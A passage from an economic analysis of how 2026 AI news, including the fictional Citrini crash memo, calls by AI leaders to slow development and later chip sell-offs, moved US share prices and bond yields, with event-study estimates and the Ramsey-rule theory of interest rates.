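3. *Office workers lose their jobs and spend less.* Employers use the savings to buy more AI, which allows more lay-offs. A product manager who earned $180,000 ends up driving for Uber for $45,000. The top 10% of earners account for more than half of US consumer spending, so Citrini supposes that a 2% fall in office jobs cuts non-essential spending by 3 to 4%. By the second quarter of 2027 the US is in recession.
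4. *Loans to software companies fail.* Zendesk, a real company that makes customer-service software, defaults on a $5 billion loan in September 2027. The losses spread to life insurers, which have put their customers' savings into similar loans, and shares crash in November.
5. *Mortgages come into doubt.* Well-paid borrowers who looked safe start to miss payments, and house prices in San Francisco fall 11% in a year. By June 2028 unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 is 38% below its peak.

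The mortgage market has not collapsed when the memo ends. If it does, the fictional analyst expects shares to fall almost as far as they did in the 2007–09 crisis, when they lost 57%.

In the first step of the essay's crisis, ServiceNow's shares fall 18% in October 2026 after its contract growth slows. Moadel reported that the real shares fell 19% late that month, also after slower contract growth.

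### Would the economy really collapse?

Economists mostly criticised the third step, in which lay-offs shrink the whole economy. Citrini says the cycle of lay-offs and AI purchases has "no natural brake", but it would continue indefinitely only if each round of lay-offs were at least as large as the one before. Suppose 100 lay-offs cause 60 more through weaker spending and extra purchases of AI, those 60 cause 36 more, and so on. The cycle would die out after a total of 100/(1 − 0.6), or 250, lay-offs. Citrini doesn't estimate how large each round would be relative to the last. The economics blogger Noah Smith similarly complained in Noahpinion's *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story* that without an explicit model, readers can't tell which assumptions produce the crash.

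In the reply from the trading firm Citadel Securities (2026), Frank Flight argued that the money companies save on wages does not disappear. For instance, in Citrini's own example, a company that used to spend $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI. Its workers lose $30 million, its AI suppliers gain $15 million, and the other $15 million becomes profit or lower prices. If the workers used to spend 90% of their pay, total spending falls only if the people who gain the $30 million spend or invest less than 90% of it. If they spend or invest half, total spending falls by $12 million, and if they spend or invest none, it falls by $27 million.

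Citrini's scenario depends on something close to the last case. The essay uses the term "Ghost GDP" for output that never circulates through the real economy. But in the same essay, the big cloud companies still spend $150–200 billion a quarter on data centres, which pays builders, electricians and chipmakers, some of them abroad.

Flight also argued that if output rises, then consumption, investment, government spending or net exports must rise with it, because they add up to output. This is a good objection to a boom in which nobody buys anything, but a weaker one to a recession, since the sum also holds when output falls, as it does in Citrini's scenario for 2027.

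His other arguments were about speed. Job advertisements for software engineers were up 11% on the year, and survey data showed no jump in daily use of AI at work. Those figures describe early 2026, but most of the damage in the essay comes later. Flight also expected rapid automation to push up the price of computing until human workers were cheaper for some tasks. That is possible, but the price of a given AI task had been falling steeply, as DeepSeek's prices had shown a year earlier.

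Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, answered no to the title question of Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026). He argued that if AI produces a flood of goods, their owners can earn billions only if prices are low enough for most people to buy them. Falling prices would also make people's savings worth more, and new products would encourage them to spend. Cowen did not claim that everyone would end up happy, and his argument works better for people with savings than for people with debts. A mortgage payment stays the same when prices and wages fall, so it takes up more of the borrower's income.

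The Nobel Prize-winning economist Paul Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, also considered debt. Technology has wiped out whole industries before, including video rental, and he could not think of a case in which this caused a financial crisis. He saw one way AI might cause one. If the losers from AI had heavy debts, they might have to cut their spending by more than the winners increased theirs, but he knew of no evidence for this. By his argument, the scenario depends on its fourth and fifth steps, the software loans and the mortgages, which the critics examined less closely than the third.

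A few writers defended parts of the essay. Alex Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* describes how automation could shrink an economy if it moved income from workers, who spend most of what they earn, to owners who already have nearly everything they want. The technology analyst Paul Kedrosky, whom Lichtenberg cites, pointed to the "Engels' pause", a period in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries when British output per person grew but wages did not. That is a precedent for workers missing out on the gains from new technology, but a poor one for a crash, because the British economy kept growing.

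The essay therefore gives investors some reasons to pay less for shares in particular companies, such as card lenders and software firms that charge per user, but much weaker reasons to expect a national collapse by 2028. An investor persuaded by it had grounds to sell some American Express shares, but little reason to sell the whole index.

### How the essay spread

The post that launched the essay on X drew 19 million views in a day, according to Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026). Linas wrote in *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis* that 16 million people had read the essay there. But a view only means that the post appeared on someone's screen, and the essay's 7,000 words take about half an hour to read. Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 crisis, shared the essay with the comment "And you think I'm bearish."

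On Monday 23 February the S&P 500 fell 1.0%, the Nasdaq Composite 1.1% and the Dow Jones Industrial Average 1.7%, or 822 points. Journalists disagreed about the essay's role in the fall. Choe's end-of-day report, *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (2026), blamed tariffs and fear of AI and did not mention Citrini. Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026) named fear of AI as the main cause but did not mention Citrini either. Two days later, Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

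Krugman compared the essay to Orson Welles's radio play of 30 October 1938, which presented *The War of the Worlds* as live news of a Martian invasion. In Krugman's account, thousands of listeners panicked because the Depression and the approach of war had already frightened them. Investors in February 2026 were nervous about tariffs and a possible US attack on Iran, so an alarming story had more effect than it would have in calmer times.

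The media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow argue that newspapers greatly exaggerated the panic of 1938. Reporters may also have given Citrini too much credit. Krugman wrote that the essay "may have played a role", but in a later interview, *Talking with Barry Ritholtz*, he said he did not know whether it had.

The timing doesn't settle whether the essay caused the fall. Investors had all of Sunday evening to read it, yet US shares opened about flat on Monday and rose briefly before they fell. News that came out on Monday would explain that pattern more easily. But the essay was still spreading that day, and many fund managers probably heard of it only at work.

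### Companies in the essay and companies left out

A better test is whether shares in the companies Citrini named fell further than shares in similar companies it didn't name. Several articles implied that they had. Small (2026), in *The Dow Dropped 800 Points*, wrote that many shares named in the essay had "tanked", then immediately discussed Datadog, CrowdStrike, Zscaler and IBM, none of which appears in the essay.

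The table compares falls on 23 February. Most are closing figures from Briefing.com, and DoorDash's is from SiliconANGLE (2026). The figures for ServiceNow, Salesforce, Zscaler, Intuit and Adobe are from Fintool (2026) and seem to date from shortly before the close.

| Type of business | Named in the essay | Not named |
|---|---|---|
| Business software | Salesforce −5.3%, ServiceNow −4.6% | Datadog −11.3%, CrowdStrike −9.9%, Zscaler −9.9%, Intuit −8.0%, Adobe −4.8%, Microsoft −3.2% |
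| Private-market investment firms | KKR −8.9%, Blue Owl −3.4% | Ares −7.0% |
| Consumer middlemen | DoorDash −6.6% | Expedia −7.4% |
| Card lenders | Capital One −8.8%, American Express −7.2% | n/a |

The seven named companies fell by 6.4% on average and the eight others by 7.7%. The essay may still have pushed shares down, because reporters list the shares that moved most. A software company that Citrini left out and that barely fell would not appear in these sources. Citrini also described whole industries, with travel-booking sites among the first to suffer, so a reader who believed the essay might sell Expedia even though it wasn't named.

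The falls in the software row are still hard to reconcile with the idea that the essay drove the day's selling. ServiceNow features heavily in the first step of the essay's story, yet it fell less than half as much as Datadog. Cybersecurity companies such as CrowdStrike had a separate problem, because Anthropic had released its tool for finding security weaknesses the previous Friday. Choe linked CrowdStrike's fall to that tool.

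The fall in card lenders' shares is the best evidence that the essay moved the market. If American Express has a beta of 1.2 and a daily standard deviation of 1.8%, its abnormal return was −6.0%, or more than three standard deviations. Card lenders had not been at the centre of the earlier AI sell-offs, and nobody reported bad news from the companies. Briefing.com attributed their fall to fear that AI would slow spending by people on high incomes, which is the third step of Citrini's story.

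DoorDash is a similar case. Smith pointed out that its app had always been easy to clone and that its profits came from its network of customers, restaurants and drivers, which coding agents could not copy. He suspected that traders had read the essay, got scared and sold the shares it mentioned. He thought the professional analysts who covered Visa and Mastercard had surely considered AI before a blogger wrote a story about it.

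### IBM and the COBOL post

IBM fell 13.1% that day, the most of any company in the Dow and its worst one-day fall since 2000. The obvious cause was a blog post that Anthropic published on the Monday about COBOL, a decades-old programming language that many banks and governments still use for their central systems, mostly on IBM computers. Anthropic wrote that its Claude Code tool could automate the early stages of modernising COBOL programs, when engineers work out what the old code does. TheStreet Pro wrote that this could cut some projects from years to quarters. It put the market for maintaining COBOL at $30 billion a year and described the work as some of IBM's most profitable.

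The essay contains nothing about IBM, COBOL or the large computers that run it, so it probably contributed little to this fall. The post had real content, but not all of it was new. Anthropic had held a webinar on modernising financial firms' old systems in August 2025 and promoted a similar use of Claude Code in January 2026.

The market reacted severely to a tool that might speed up the first stage of replacing COBOL. IBM lost about $32 billion in value in a day. Suppose it had a third of the COBOL market and kept 30% of the revenue as profit, or $3 billion a year. If investors valued that business at fifteen times its profit, it was worth $45 billion, and the loss was about 70% of that.

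Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, ran an event study of these days using 31 companies in three groups: eight vendors that earn money from old systems, including IBM, Accenture and Oracle; sixteen financial companies that rely on such systems; and seven software and infrastructure companies as controls. Gong measured abnormal returns against the average of the controls instead of the whole market. From 23 to 25 February, the average cumulative abnormal return was −6.4% for the vendors (standard error 1.4 points) and −2.6% for the financial companies (standard error 0.6 points).

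Nearly all of this happened on Monday 23 February. The vendors' figure for 24 and 25 February together was −0.9% and the financial companies' was +0.3%, which leaves −5.5% and −2.9% for the 23rd.

Gong calls the exercise exploratory, and the sample is very small. IBM accounts for about 1.6 points of the vendors' unadjusted average fall. The t-statistic of −4.6 assumes that the eight shares moved independently, and it would shrink to about −2.2 if every pair had a correlation of 0.3. Shares of companies whose official filings contained more terms such as "COBOL" and "mainframe" did not fall significantly further than the others.

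The controls were a poor benchmark that Monday. They included ServiceNow and Salesforce, which Citrini had named, as well as Microsoft, Amazon, Adobe and Intuit. Those six fell by an average of about 4.7%. Gong's figures therefore measure how much worse the other groups did than shares that investors were also selling for fear of AI, and the vendors' full loss was larger than 5.5%.

The study cannot separate the effect of the essay from that of the COBOL post because both fall in the same window, but the financial companies' shares offer a clue. If the post was right, banks and card lenders could replace their old systems more cheaply, which should have helped their shares or at least not hurt them, yet they fell. The essay gave investors a reason to sell two of these companies, American Express and Capital One, but so would a general fear of recession, which the tariff news could have caused.

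### Tariffs and other news

The previous Friday, the Supreme Court had struck down many of President Trump's tariffs, and shares had risen. Trump replied with a 10% tariff on imports from around the world, raised it to 15% on Saturday, and on Monday morning threatened countries that tried to reopen their trade deals. The European Union paused its approval of a deal with the US, and India suspended talks.

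Tariffs should hurt companies that import what they sell, and some of them fell. Briefing.com listed the furniture and kitchenware retailer Williams-Sonoma down 6.0%, the clothing company Lululemon down 4.9% and Nike down 3.6%. But Walmart, a huge importer, rose 2.3%. Shares in makers of food and household goods gained 1.5% as a group and healthcare shares 1.2%, while a large fund of software shares lost 4.7%. Tariffs alone would not produce that ranking, which looks more like the earlier AI sell-offs.

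Several other things happened on the same day:

- Snow cancelled thousands of flights in the north-eastern US, and United Airlines fell 5.2%.
- Investment firms were already under pressure because Blue Owl had restricted withdrawals the week before. That weakens the case for blaming the essay for KKR's fall.
- Nassim Taleb, the author of *The Black Swan*, warned of bankruptcies among software companies. The Edge Singapore listed his warning alongside the essay and the COBOL post as one of three triggers for the selling.

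The yield on ten-year US government bonds fell about 5 basis points, to 4.03%. Yields also fall in Citrini's story, as investors lose faith in the economy, but a trade dispute can lower them too. Comments from the Federal Reserve that day would, if anything, have pushed yields up. Christopher Waller, one of two governors who had voted against keeping interest rates steady in January, now called a cut in March a "coin flip".

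### What happened to prices afterwards

There is little evidence that the falls reversed in the following days. Over the seven trading days from 19 to 27 February, Gong's vendors had a CAR of −7.6% and the financial companies −4.8%, both worse than over the three days to the 25th. However, software shares rose on 24 February, when Anthropic announced plug-ins that worked with existing vendors' products, so the vendors could have recovered some of their losses and still lagged behind Gong's controls.

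The later fall in software shares and their recovery by October are very weak evidence of the Citrini essay's effect, because company results, new AI products and a change of mood all came in between. The S&P 500 closed on 23 February almost exactly where it had started the year, and in late November it was slightly up for the year. The collapse in the index that the essay describes, which starts only after October 2026, had not begun by then.

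Citrini and Shah did not disclose in the essay whether they held positions in the shares they named, though they address readers "as investors". If they had bet on a fall in DoorDash or American Express, they would have profited from frightening people. Even without such a bet, a newsletter that sells share ideas gains subscribers from a famous article. A bet would be a reason to read the essay more sceptically, but it would not change the estimate of how much selling the essay caused.

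### How much of the fall was due to the essay?

The Dow's 822-point fall made the headlines, but it exaggerates the essay's importance. The Dow adds up the prices of 30 shares and divides the total by a number that was about 0.16 in early 2026, so a $1 fall in any share lowers the index by about six points. IBM's fall of $33.78 lowered it by a little over 200 points, a quarter of the total, and American Express's fall lowered it by about 150. The two companies therefore caused over 40% of the Dow's fall, and the essay doesn't explain IBM's loss, the larger of the two.

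The companies named in the essay mattered less to the S&P 500, which weights companies by market value. Based on approximate share counts, American Express, Capital One and KKR together lost about $37 billion. Visa and Mastercard were together worth around $1 trillion, so a fall of about 4% would add $40 billion. Including DoorDash and Blackstone, the total was roughly $90 billion, or 15% of the index's loss of nearly $600 billion. Microsoft and Amazon, which the essay doesn't name, lost about $145 billion.

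The essay might have caused as little as half of that $90 billion, since Blue Owl's troubles and fear of recession affected the same companies. At most, it might have caused all of it and added to the fall in software shares. Software companies in the index lost roughly $200 billion, but Anthropic's tools, Taleb's warning and three weeks of downward momentum also contributed, so half is a generous estimate of the essay's share. The essay might therefore account for about $45 billion to $190 billion, or between a tenth and a third of the day's fall.

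Those figures depend on rough guesses about how much of the fall to attribute to each cause, and an event study of a single day can't test them. The essay may well have caused most of the fall in American Express and DoorDash. Its estimated effect on the S&P 500 is 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points, and the index often moves by more than that on a day with no news.

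## September to December 2026: a call to slow AI and a longer sell-off

Chip shares fell on Monday 14 September 2026 after the heads of the leading AI companies called for slower development over the weekend, and almost everyone connected the two events. The fall of 23 February had been harder to explain because it had too many possible causes to separate. The Nasdaq Composite lost only 0.6% on 14 September. In November it fell 5.5% in one day and about 10% in one week, and news organisations gave several different reasons.

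### The call for a slowdown

On Saturday 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a 3,800-word essay asking AI companies to improve their models more slowly, so that safety work could keep up. He also wanted independent auditors and global rules, according to the New York Times report *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026). An Anthropic employee had resigned over safety days before. Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed on social media that the pace should slow.

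On Sunday, before any market had opened, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Warning May Weigh on Chips, But Trade Seen Intact* (2026) reported that chipmakers and their suppliers might be hit hardest by any selling on Monday. It named the right shares before they fell, whereas most explanations of a market fall come afterwards, when it is easy to find a cause that fits.

Share prices fell in Asia, then in Europe and the US. SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, lost 11%, the memory-chip maker SK Hynix lost 6.4%, and the Philadelphia semiconductor index lost nearly 6%, according to 樊 (2026), in *血流成河！芯片产业链蒸发超5000亿美元，特朗普大怒，AI“刹车”风暴如何演绎*. CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) reported that Nvidia closed down 3.4%, the memory-chip maker Micron 5.3% and the S&P 500 0.5%.

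The indexes fell so little partly because some of their largest stocks rose. By mid-morning Alphabet was up almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta 1.4% (Roytburg, 2026, *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*).

### Why chipmakers fell most

Gil Luria of D.A. Davidson told Roytburg that a slowdown would hurt the companies that sell AI equipment much more than the hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies that buy it. If AI improved more slowly, the hyperscalers could stop building and rely on the data centres they already had. For example, if a cloud company generated $100 billion of cash a year from its business and spent $80 billion on data centres, halving that spending would raise its free cash flow from $20 billion to $60 billion and reduce its suppliers' sales by $40 billion.

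The split between buyers and sellers is the best evidence that the essay moved prices. Oil was above $108 a barrel that Monday, the ten-year US government bond yield had touched 5%, and the Federal Reserve seemed likely to raise interest rates that week. But those worries should have hurt Alphabet and Microsoft too.

Nvidia's fall would prove little by itself. If its beta is 2 and its daily standard deviation is 3.5%, the S&P 500's fall accounts for 1 of the 3.4 points, and the remaining 2.4 are less than one standard deviation. Nvidia was also falling before the essay appeared. Yicai's *“AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元* (2026) reported that it lost 8.3% over the five trading days after 4 September, which include the 14th because of a public holiday. Nvidia had therefore lost about 5% in the four days before investors could react to Amodei.

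It is also debatable how much of the news was new. Luria pointed out that no laboratory had announced a halt to training. Yicai had reported in August that OpenAI was pausing frontier training for two weeks because its safety systems could not keep up, so investors already knew that a laboratory might slow down. Analysts at Bernstein, quoted in Caixin's *全球芯片、AI股齐跌 Anthropic、OpenAI等呼吁放缓AI引发恐慌* (2026), argued that a slowdown is not a pause, and that most demand for chips came from running models, not training them. Other commentators doubted the executives' motives. Still, Amodei and Altman decide how much computing their companies buy, so investors can learn more from a change in their stated intentions than from an outsider's fictional memo.

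Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, which 樊 listed as another cause of the sell-off. That would explain SoftBank's fall particularly well, although OpenAI's plan to list in 2027 had been public since August.

### The recovery by late September

The selling continued on Tuesday. The Nasdaq 100 lost 1.5% over the two days, or more than $600 billion, according to The Business Times' *AI whiplash jolts stocks as sentiment lurches from fear to greed* (2026). The following Monday, 21 September, Meta's shares jumped 11% because its new personal assistant, Muse, was proving popular, and traders bought AI shares again. The Nasdaq Composite closed at a record high the next day, six trading days after the sell-off began. "This has been a narrative market and the narrative changes every other week," said the fund manager Nancy Tengler.

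The Fed had raised interest rates on 16 September, which should have made a recovery less likely. Nvidia's shares still recovered within three weeks, since Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026) dates their peak to 6 October.

The quick rebound suggests that investors overreacted, but the popularity of Muse was new information. Investors could have been right to sell on the 14th, when spending on chips looked less certain, and to buy a week later, when customers seemed to want AI products. They may also have noticed that no company had stopped training. The price movements fit all of these explanations.

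### 5 November: a fall one day late

In the US midterm elections on 3 November, Democrats won both chambers of Congress and several governorships, including that of Texas, where many data centres are being built. Voters also passed most of the 41 local measures to slow data-centre building, according to *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (Gioino, 2026).

On Wednesday 4 November the Dow rose 3%, its best performance after a midterm election in 44 years. Investors seemed to hope that a divided government would mean steadier policy. On Thursday the S&P 500 fell 4.4% and the Nasdaq 5.5%. The chip index fell 12%, Nvidia 9% and AMD 17%.

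The explanations overlapped a good deal:

- The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026), a Reuters report, named the election, which might hold up data-centre building. It added that smaller companies were struggling to raise money and that investors doubted the returns on AI spending.
- Almazora (2026), in *Markets plunge*, also blamed the threat to data-centre building.
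- Compton (2026), in *Stocks plunge as Dem midterm sweep fuels AI regulatory concerns*, put regulation in the headline.
- Nicastro (2026), in *Markets Plummet On AI Fears*, combined regulation by the next Congress with doubts that the building boom could last.
- Fitzgerald (2026), in *AI fears overtake Democratic sweep as Nasdaq enters correction territory*, seemed to treat the AI fears and the election as rivals, but the article's summary says that investors expected more regulation and congressional oversight.

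Most reporters blamed the election but disagreed about which part of it mattered, which affects which shares should fall. A federal law on AI models would mainly hurt the laboratories, and President Trump, who had promised in September to protect the AI industry, could veto it. Limits on construction would hurt builders, power companies and chipmakers, and governors and local voters can impose them without federal action.

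Wednesday's prices fit the construction story well. The electricity company Vistra fell 14% and the equipment maker Vertiv fell 13%, while the S&P 500 rose 1.6%. If Vertiv has a beta of 2, its abnormal return was about −16%. Hyperscalers rose, as Luria's argument implies they should if they have to build less.

Thursday is harder to explain, because the election results were a day old. Investors may have taken an extra day to react, as they took a week to react to DeepSeek's R1. But there was also other news. Arm and Qualcomm each fell about 11% after weak results from technology companies, South Korean shares dropped 5.3% overnight, and Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was tightening its oversight of some data-centre projects. Investors who had bought AI shares with borrowed money may also have had to sell after Wednesday's losses.

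The size of the fall is puzzling too. Analysts at the bank UBS thought that construction pauses could put about 30% of the US data-centre capacity due in 2028 at risk. If Nvidia is worth 25 times its yearly profit, losing 30% of one year's profit would reduce its value by 0.3/25, or 1.2%. To justify a 9% fall, an investor would have to expect a loss of that size for seven or eight years running, or much slower growth afterwards. Either is possible if opposition to data centres keeps spreading, but both go well beyond the UBS estimate.

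### The week ending 20 November

The Nasdaq lost about 10% in the week to Friday 20 November, nearly its worst week since March 2020. On the Friday alone, it fell 5.3% and the S&P 500 fell 3.7%. Nvidia lost 13.8%, although it had published strong results that week. Anthropic's shares, which had started trading on the Thursday, fell 9.1%.

This time the list of suspects was longer:

- NPR's *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (2026), an Associated Press report, named high share prices and heavy spending on AI, the midterm elections, and the downfall of Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November. US officials suspected that a woman with whom Huang had had an affair had ties to Chinese intelligence.
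- NPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026) started instead with the Fed's interest-rate rise in September, which made borrowing dearer for AI companies, before turning to the midterms and Nvidia.
- Xinhua linked Nvidia's fall to reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission was examining its accounting.
- Lichtenberg (2026), in *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'*, cited a Reuters report that blamed slower data-centre expansion, borrowing costs and Huang's departure, and added a new threat by Trump to tax US companies that build data centres abroad.

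The Stochastic Parrot's *The same 3.7% AI selloff, and the causes the desks gave* (2026) compared eleven news reports about that Friday. It sorted their explanations into AI share prices, the midterms, the Fed and Nvidia's own troubles, and found no report that ruled out another's cause. AI models run the site and write its articles, so the tally may contain errors, but the reports listed above show the same overlap.

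Some of these causes fit the day's prices poorly. Fear of higher interest rates should push bond yields up, but the ten-year yield fell from 5.04% to 4.93%. Investors already thought a December rate rise was nearly certain, so it was not new information. Higher rates may well have weakened AI companies over the previous two months without causing the fall on the 20th.

Nvidia's troubles don't explain its competitors' losses. AMD, which would probably win customers if Nvidia were in disarray, fell 13.3%, and Micron fell 13.9%. An inquiry into Nvidia's accounts might make investors nervous about other chip companies, especially those that help finance their customers. But if the main news had been about Nvidia, its shares should have fallen clearly further than the rest.

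Doubts about AI profits fit the sell-off better. Michael Antonelli, a strategist at the investment firm Baird, thought investors were giving up the idea that AI companies could spend without limit. But Chris Larkin of the broker E*Trade thought sentiment drove most of the sell-off, because the economy and company profits looked healthy, and Bénédicte Lowe of BNP Paribas described "panic selling". Larkin and Antonelli could both be right if a reasonable doubt about spending set off a panic.

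Anthropic's share sale, the largest ever, may also have contributed to the sell-off. It raised $81 billion that week, and funds that sold other AI shares to pay for it would have pushed those prices down even if their view of AI had not changed.

Reporters also differed on how widely the selling had spread. Xinhua counted falls in ten of the S&P 500's eleven sectors, while the Associated Press wrote that most shares outside technology rose. Both can be correct, because a sector's return depends mostly on its largest companies. Amazon and Tesla, for example, can pull down the consumer sector even when most other companies in it rise.

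### 4 December: two new facts

On Friday 4 December the S&P 500 fell 1.5% and the Nasdaq 2.4%. The Nasdaq still ended the day 7% above its close on 20 November.

This drop followed reports about two companies. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was behind its internal revenue target, and Semafor reported that Nvidia would probably miss the deadline for filing its quarterly accounts. The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026), another Reuters article, led with Nvidia. Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as OpenAI Sinks Tech Stocks* attributed the drop to OpenAI. The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026) cited both companies.

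Share prices suggest that worries about OpenAI were a more likely cause of the fall than Nvidia's late accounts. Nvidia lost 7.8%, no more than Broadcom (7.8%) or AMD (8.0%), though neither of those had late accounts. Worries about Nvidia could still have lowered all three, because investors who sell a fund of chip shares push them down together. But Oracle, which makes no AI chips and depends heavily on OpenAI's orders, also fell, to its lowest price in more than three years.

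SoftBank's trading in Tokyo is the best clue to the cause. Its shares were up 15% early in the day and finished down 7% after the OpenAI report, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). That is a fall of about 19% from the early price. The US jobs report, which showed a surprise loss of 6,000 jobs, came out hours after the Tokyo market had closed, so it could not have caused SoftBank's reversal.

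The OpenAI report gave investors good reason to ask how the company would pay for its contract with Oracle, which averages $60 billion a year over five years. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) put OpenAI's revenue at about $50 billion a year, roughly unchanged in two months and nearly 20% below target.

The jobs figures may even have helped shares outside technology by making further interest-rate rises less likely. Bond yields fell, and more shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell. Technology shares lost about 3.8%. If they make up a third of the index, they account for about 1.3 of the 1.5 percentage points it lost.

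### How a fall gets its explanation

The Associated Press article on 4 December was time-stamped 3:15 pm, 45 minutes before the close, and Fitzgerald's on 5 November dates from about 11 am in New York, 90 minutes after trading began. Both name a cause. A market reporter on deadline looks through the morning's news for something bad enough to explain the fall, then calls a few strategists, who have read the same news.

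The midterms show how flexible such explanations can be. The Democrats' victory was given as the reason for a rally on Wednesday 4 November and for a rout on Thursday. Both could be right, since a divided government might be good for most companies and bad for data-centre builders. But the election would also have explained a rise on Thursday, so the fact that it fits the fall is no reason to prefer it over other explanations.

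This can happen even to a careful reporter. Suppose the reporter thinks fear of higher interest rates and doubt about AI profits are equally likely causes of a fall, then sees that chip shares have dropped much further than food shares. If that pattern has a 90% chance of appearing under either cause, the odds stay at 1 to 1, and fifty more chip prices would not change them.

Now suppose, using invented probabilities, that yields had a 10% chance of falling on the same day if the cause was interest rates and a 70% chance if it was AI profits. A fall in yields would then move the odds to 7 to 1 in favour of AI profits. Some explanations are too vague to test this way. The headline of CBS News' *Stocks crater as investors recoil from tech companies amid AI risks* (2026) gives "AI risks" as the cause of the 5 November fall, which is so broad that hardly any price would contradict it.

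The articles on these falls also gave reasons for them, whereas newspapers have found no reason for about one in six of the large US market moves since 1900. When nervous investors sell because others are selling, no obvious news explains the fall, but journalists still have to write a headline.

### Data that would separate the causes

The main suspects make different predictions once one looks beyond the chip shares:

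| Suspected cause | What should fall furthest | Ten-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| Higher interest rates | Companies that borrow heavily, and those whose profits lie far in the future | Up |
| Limits on data-centre building | Builders and power suppliers, then chipmakers; hyperscalers might gain | Little change, or down |
| Poor returns on AI spending | Chipmakers and suppliers to the laboratories; hyperscalers would suffer too | Down |
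| Trouble at Nvidia | Nvidia, with AMD falling less or rising | Little change |

Hyperscalers are the most useful group for telling the second cause from the third. On 5 November Amazon and Alphabet fell 2.2% and Microsoft 3.6%, while the S&P 500 fell 4.4%. The falls alone suggest worry about poor returns, but all three companies did better than the market, which points more to a construction scare. However, AI shares caused much of the index's fall, and four of the eleven sectors rose that day, so large companies that have little to do with AI would be a fairer comparison.

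Credit markets can test the financing explanation. A credit default swap insures a lender against a borrower's default, and its spread is the yearly price of the insurance. On 5 November the spread for CoreWeave, which borrows heavily to buy chips and rent them out, reached a record 1,267.9 basis points, according to The Straits Times. Insuring $10 million of its debt therefore cost about $1.27 million a year. If lenders would get back 40% of their money after a default, the seller of the insurance breaks even when

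chance of default per year × (1 − 0.4) = 0.127

which gives a chance of about 21% a year. The same sum for Intel, whose spread was 149.7 basis points, gives 2.5%.

So investors were seriously worried about CoreWeave's debts, but the record alone doesn't show why. A company that cannot get permission to build may also fail to repay its lenders. If debt was the main worry, heavy borrowers should have fallen further than companies with the same customers and little debt, but on 5 November CoreWeave fell 10% and AMD fell 17%. CoreWeave had already lost much of its value since early October, so financing trouble may have lowered its share price earlier. Daily figures for its spread from September would show when lenders became alarmed and whether share prices fell afterwards.

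Matching prices to news minute by minute would give the clearest evidence. If the Nvidia filing caused the fall on 4 December, chip shares should have dropped within minutes of Semafor's article. On 20 November, one analyst wrote at 12:59 pm that the Dow was up for the day, but it closed down 1.9%. Whatever made investors sell shares outside technology probably happened that afternoon, which would rule out the midterms, the September rate rise and Huang's resignation as the immediate trigger.

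## Many model releases together: what bond yields and share returns do on average

Averaging over many releases should largely cancel out the effects of other news, which pushes prices up about as often as down, as long as AI companies don't choose their release dates with the market in mind. Suppose the yield on ten-year US government bonds typically moves by 6 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) a day. Over the 31 trading days centred on one release, it would move by about 33 basis points for reasons unrelated to AI. Averaged over 30 separate releases, these unrelated moves would come to only about 6 basis points, so an effect of 15 basis points, too small to detect around a single release, would begin to show.

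Economists have studied how bonds and shares respond on average across many AI model releases. The bond results are more surprising, because yields have tended to fall on good news about AI, while the best-known theory predicts a rise.

### What AI should do to interest rates

AI news can change both a company's profits and the return its shareholders demand, so share prices are hard to interpret. A government bond pays fixed sums on fixed dates, so its price depends mainly on how much people value money in the future compared with money today. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that very powerful AI should shift this relative value in a predictable direction.

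Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has little reason to save, because an extra dollar will matter less by then. If most people expect this, lenders become scarce and borrowers have to offer more. The simplest version of the argument is the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate (the interest rate minus inflation) and g is the yearly growth of consumption. ρ measures how much people prefer spending now to spending later, and σ measures how willing they are to shift spending between years. If σ = 1 and ρ = 1%, growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%. Growth of 30%, which Chow and colleagues use as the benchmark for AI that transforms the economy, gives 31%.

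Fear of extinction also raises r, because people who might not live to spend their savings will save less. A 5% yearly chance of extinction adds about 5 percentage points to ρ and therefore to r. Investors should demand higher interest whether they think AI will make everyone rich or kill everyone. These beliefs may move share prices in opposite directions, since expecting extinction would lower them and expecting riches might raise them.

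Uncertainty about growth lowers r, because people who can't tell how fast the economy will grow save more as a precaution. The reduction is Var/(2σ²), where Var is the variance of growth. With σ = 1, a standard deviation of 2 percentage points lowers r by only 0.02 points, but one of 20 points lowers it by 2 points. Growth could leave r unchanged if people care only about being richer than their neighbours, or if AI keeps creating new things worth buying, so that an extra dollar stays as useful as before. Extinction risk would still raise r in either case.

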